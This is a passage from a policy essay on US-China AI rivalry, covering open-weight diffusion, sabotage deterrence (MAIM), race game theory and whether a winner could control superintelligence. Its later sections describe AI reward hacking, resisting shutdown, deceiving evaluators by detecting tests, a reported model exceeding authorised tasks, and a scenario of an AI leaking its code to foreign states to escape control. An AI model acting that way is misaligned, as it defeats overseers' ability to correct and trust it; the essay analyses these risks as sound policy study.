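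If the ally chooses the Chinese model, the United States loses revenue and the ability to cut off the ally's access, but it keeps some influence through hardware. The largest open-weight models need powerful data centres, which mostly run on American-designed chips. Many allies will probably use both countries' models. They might use Chinese models for translation and customer service, but pay for American ones in defence and intelligence, where working with the United States matters and regulators may reject Chinese software at any price. The United States would then keep its influence over the most sensitive work but lose much of the larger commercial market.

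Restrictions make more sense when a model is dangerous. Refusing to sell a model that can break into power grids may mean losing some customers, but it keeps the model from people who would misuse it until someone publishes an equivalent.

### When almost anyone can use it

Fearon suggests that AI's larger effect on security may be to strengthen small groups and weak states rather than to help one great power dominate another. If AI made engineered diseases, attacks on power grids or other means of mass harm easy to acquire, many more governments could make themselves more dangerous to coerce, as North Korea has with nuclear weapons. The strongest country would lose the most from that change, because it does the most coercing.

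Such groups and states wouldn't need the best models. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that a great power might arm a proxy with AI, or an attacker might steal it. They also warn that a model behind the frontier may be good enough to attack with but not to defend with, especially in biology and cyberspace. A defender has to protect everything because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. A six-month American lead over China would offer little protection against a group that needed only last year's capability.

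Weak states may not gain much lasting power this way. A contagious disease is a poor deterrent, since it could spread back and kill the people who released it. A cyber weapon can't deter anyone while it is secret, and revealing it helps the victim fix the weakness it exploits. Small groups also need equipment, materials and people they can trust, which a model can't supply directly.

Fear of such attacks could even increase American influence. Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that good cyber and biological defences increasingly require close relations with AI developers and reliable compute. A frightened ally might therefore accept more dependence on the United States in return for protection, as allies have long relied on American nuclear forces. Such an arrangement would work only if American defences stopped most attacks and allies trusted Washington to keep providing them.

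RAND researchers have also described eight possible futures with AGI, in which who gains depends heavily on how centralised its development is. If only a few large projects can build AGI, one state may be able to control it and gain a great advantage. That state could be the United States or a rival, so centralisation would not necessarily favour the United States. If many developers can build it, power may spread to other states, companies and small groups, and governments may be unable to direct the result.

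Almost all frontier models come from a few companies in two countries. Access to capable AI is much less centralised than its development, because Chinese companies publish models that are only months behind the best. Forecasts based only on who can train the best model will therefore tend to exaggerate American power.

Chinese developers' decisions about publishing their models may therefore affect American influence as much as anything Washington does. If they stopped releasing their best models, perhaps because Beijing judged them too dangerous or too valuable, countries without frontier AI would again have to choose between two suppliers, and access to American models would be worth more. If they keep publishing, the United States can still withhold its own best models from small groups and hostile states, but this would delay those users' access to the same capabilities by no more than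 about a year.

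## How rivals could respond, and whether the leader would control its AI

If AI made the United States more powerful, China and Russia would react, probably more strongly the more threatening the gain looked. Forecasts of American dominance are often unsound because they compare a future United States, strengthened by AI, with China and Russia as they are now.

Military spending gives a rough idea of how much a rival's response could matter. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025. If AI made every American dollar 50 percent more effective and did nothing for China, the effective ratio would rise to about 4.3. But if China then raised its military spending from 1.7 percent of output to the American 3.1 percent, its budget would grow from $336 billion to about $613 billion, and the ratio would fall to 2.3, lower than before the AI gain. This is an illustration, not a forecast,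 because money takes years to become ships and missiles, and Washington could raise its own budget again.

### The responses open to China and Russia

China could also invest more in AI. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States founded NASA and the research agency now called DARPA within a year. An American breakthrough in AI could prompt a similar response from China, although more spending wouldn't quickly get it the chips it would need.

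Russia has less room to increase spending, since its armed forces already take 7.5 percent of a much smaller economy. Its cheapest response is to make its nuclear forces larger or harder to find, and China is already working on both. Neither country would have to match American data centres to do this. China's entire military budget is less than half what five American companies may spend in 2026.

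Alliances could help either side. Russia and China could share sensors, energy and data, and Russia can already download Chinese open-weight models. But states sometimes join the side they expect to win, and two dozen governments and organisations have signed up to the American Pax Silica initiative.

China's best economic weapons are its restrictions on minerals and its position next to Taiwan. A blockade of the island could cut American developers off from most of their new chips. It would hurt Chinese developers less, because export controls already keep many of those chips out of China. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.

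### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

How strongly China responds will depend partly on whether its leaders think they are competing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that they do. China's AI work lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when Washington fears China.

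Mazarr reaches a similar view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. According to most reports on their thinking, Chinese officials expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. They don't see a moment of strategic defeat approaching.

But Chinese companies clearly want to reach the frontier. They have copied American models on a large scale and worked hard to get restricted chips. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A company could get close to superintelligence while its government was still focused mainly on factories, and the government could then take over the project.

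The evidence suggests that China's frontier AI development is closer to commercial competition, under a government more interested in adoption, than to a national crash programme. Chinese developers still publish many of their best models, which a state seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to allow. A secret programme could exist alongside them, but a large one would probably leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, and correctly suspected a bomb project. Analysts could watch for leading Chinese laboratories ceasing to publish, or for large numbers of chips going to a few closed sites.

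China might also misread the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. These military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing could therefore respond to a private company's breakthrough as if the Pentagon had made it, even if the company and the Pentagon were opposing each other in court.

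### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage an American bid for AI monopoly. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, then turn to cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. In their view, no state dares to bid for dominance because every state knows it would provoke this response. They think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They would combine deterrence with ordinary competition and efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

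Under this doctrine, a rival has reason to strike both because the United States might use superintelligence against it and because the United States might lose control of it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that if an American system disempowered both countries, China would be no better off than under American dominance. China would therefore feel safe only if it trusted the United States both to control its superintelligence and not to use it against China.

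Most critics think the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the features that made nuclear deterrence stable and find most of them missing or doubtful for AI sabotage. The table gives the main features.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | The enemy launches missiles | Progress comes in small steps, and no single step is obviously the one to stop |
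| Warning in time | Sensors detect the missiles | Developers can hide data centres, and outsiders may misjudge what a model can do |
| A known culprit | Usually obvious | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| A response that works | Surviving missiles destroy cities | The target can rebuild or move its training elsewhere |
| Weapons that stay under control | Warheads do nothing by themselves | An advanced AI might escape its operators |

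Critics have paid particular attention to the problem of warning. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the doctrine's proponents acknowledge. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a separate critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what would have to change for the doctrine to meet the conditions for deterrence.

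Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that either country could carry out the threat. As Mazarr recounts, they argue that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may start a war over a misreading. MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first, unlike nuclear peace, which rested on each side's ability to retaliate.

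A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, evidently by one of the doctrine's authors, proposes a specific red line: thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Such a project would probably run for months, long enough for rivals to detect and disrupt it, and governments could negotiate further red lines. Another defender of the paper adds that states could deliberately keep their projects vulnerable to attack by concentrating their computers in known places and not hardening them. These replies make the red line clearer but leave the other problems largely unsolved. From outside a company, automated research looks much like the company's other computing, and American companies already use AI for a growing share of their research.

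The critics may still underrate limited sabotage. An attack that delays the leader by four months would erase a four-month lead, even if every damaged machine is running again by then. The main protection for the United States is that several of its companies have models of similar quality, so a saboteur would have to delay all of them at about the same time.

### The race as a game

Game theory helps explain why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, the harm from accidents, misuse or war.

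Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. When both countries are cautious, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If only the United States accelerates, it expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 66, and China expects 34. The table gives the American payoff first.

| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
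| **United States: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by accelerating (66 against 60, or 50 against 34), and the same is true for China. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16, which is more than the cost of 10. If the cost were 30, each country would still get 60 under mutual caution, but a country that accelerated alone would get only 46, so neither would want to abandon mutual caution. Mutual acceleration would also be stable, however, because a country that slowed down alone would get 14 instead of 30.

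In that second case, the result depends on trust. With a cost of 30, the United States should be cautious only if it thinks the chance of China being cautious is above 16 ÷ 30, or about 53 percent. If the cost were 100, any chance above 16 percent would be enough. Agreement that the danger is severe can therefore partly make up for poor verification.

Verification of AI arms control agreements will probably be poor. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look so alike. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware.

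Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Caution is easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, because the returns before it arrives matter more than the payoff from AGI itself. With the numbers in the table, caution must earn at least 0.7 points more per round than acceleration if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 6 points more if the chance is 50 percent. This is hard to achieve when faster developers tend to win more customers.

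The model treats the countries as equals, but the United States and China are not equal. A country that would probably win anyway gains less from taking risks. If accelerating raised America's chance of being first from 80 to 90 percent, the gain would be worth 8 points, less than the 10 points it would lose by accelerating. So the leader may have less reason to race than its rival does, if the rival also holds back.

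*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models what happens when the two countries can sabotage each other. Cooperation again produces the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Wonder weapons and the possibility of a first strike make cooperation even harder. It becomes possible when the model adds growing dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI. The payoffs in both papers are assumptions, so the models can show which beliefs would lead to a race but not whether Chinese and American leaders hold them.

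### Why preventive attack would be hard to choose

In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a motive isn't enough, because leaders must also decide that an attack would leave them better off. Crippling the large and varied American AI industry would require a major attack, which the United States could trace and answer with conventional or nuclear forces. A small act of sabotage is easier to hide but does less damage.

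China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them. In that case, destroying American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and would find it hard to justify a nuclear war over data centres. The researchers still think such a war could happen, especially if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Mueller himself cites Japan as a warning, because it started a disastrous war in 1941 when its leaders found the alternative intolerable.

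A country trying to stop a rival from getting AGI is therefore most likely to use deniable sabotage and least likely to launch an all-out attack. The United States could also be the attacker. Mueller notes that a country that already had AGI might strike to stop others from getting it, and some advocates of American dominance expect something close to this.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, recommends preparing to absorb such attacks. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. MAIM's defenders propose almost the opposite, which is to keep data centres vulnerable. Hardening the industry protects the leader's progress but may alarm a rival that was counting on sabotage as a last resort.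 Mueller acknowledges that a country can't maximise both protection and reassurance, though he thinks most resilience measures threaten nobody.

### Promising not to use the advantage

The United States could also try to remove China's motive for attacking. Patell and Guest propose a strategy of restraint, in which the country shows that it would not threaten other states' survival even if AI made this easy. The strategy doesn't require it to stop building powerful AI. It could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave, and change the rules on who can authorise the use of force.

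The first of two obstacles to making such a promise credible is that AI could greatly increase American power. Breaking a promise might damage the country's reputation and lose it some trade, which matters a great deal today but might matter little to a state that dominated all others. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough and then break its word. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the country gained from it.

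The second obstacle is that governments change. Chinese leaders might believe everything the current president says and still worry about the next president, or about how holding so much power would change the current one.

Restraint is easier if China is unsure that it faces a threat. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy their government. The overall chance of that outcome is 7.5 percent. If American promises lower the last of the three chances to 20 percent, the overall chance falls to 3 percent. That might be too low to justify a war, even though Chinese leaders would be far from fully believing the promises. The promises also need to last only until China expects to catch up.

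Mazarr would add a formal commitment by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. He thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither country could gain total dominance in a single moment and there will be time to build trust. If it arrives faster than he expects, such commitments will be much harder to establish in time. American officials also make restraint less believable when they speak of winning AI as if nothing else mattered. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for it, but companies looking for investors have little reason to follow that advice.

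### Whether the winner would control its AI

The conclusions so far depend on the country that builds superintelligence being able to control it. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes control less likely, because it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. In the worst case, neither the United States nor China wins because the AI itself takes power.

Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour they want, but a capable system may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rewards also shape what a system does without revealing why it does it, so two systems that behave identically in training could behave very differently afterwards. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A superintelligence could therefore resist its operators even if it didn't hate them and wasn't conscious.

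An AI trying to escape human control could also exploit the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system might send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. The American lead would then give weaker states a reason to help the AI escape.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking AI includes systems well short of superintelligence, and a system that seeks power may not gain it. James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully reason about an intelligence that people can't yet conceive of. This is a fair objection to detailed predictions of AI takeover, and equally to detailed predictions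 of what an obedient superintelligence would do for the United States.

Besides the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, there was another sign in 2026 that developers can't take control of their AI for granted. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

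The decision is encouraging in one way, because OpenAI found the model's faults and held it back. But frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a good test result is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a bad result is that it is dangerous.

Loss of control could start the kind of conflict described above. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible. If the agents had come from an American company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate.

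### Does caution cost the leader its lead?

Supporters of a faster pace reply that too much caution could let China overtake the United States, and that China might be less careful. This objection is serious because the public U.S. lead is only a few months. Safety takes time, and OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Even so, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have set OpenAI back little. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model on Epoch AI's index. Other American companies had kept working in the meantime, so the national lead never depended on that one release. Withholding a product is also less of a setback than halting research, because the company can keep learning from the model and could still let the government use it. A pause in training by every American developer would test the national lead much more, although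 it would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

The chance that the United States ends up with a superintelligence it can use depends on both speed and control. Suppose a careful approach gives it a 60 percent chance of being first and, if it is first, a 90 percent chance of keeping control. The combined chance is 54 percent. If racing raises the first figure to 75 percent but lowers the second to 70 percent, the combined chance falls to 52.5 percent. Racing would come out ahead if the loss of control were smaller, so the case for it depends on how much safety the extra speed gives up, which its advocates rarely estimate.

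Caution may also help a country before superintelligence arrives. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that AI's value to a country depends on what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. Even a modest advantage in handling these could grow into a decisive one over time. If AI added 3 percent a year to one country's output but accidents removed 2 percent, a rival that gained 2 percent and lost half a percent would pull ahead. This argument is strongest if AI develops over decades and accidents are frequent but limited. If superintelligence is only a year or two away, a country has little time to benefit from a better safety record, and much more depends on whether it can control its first superintelligent system.
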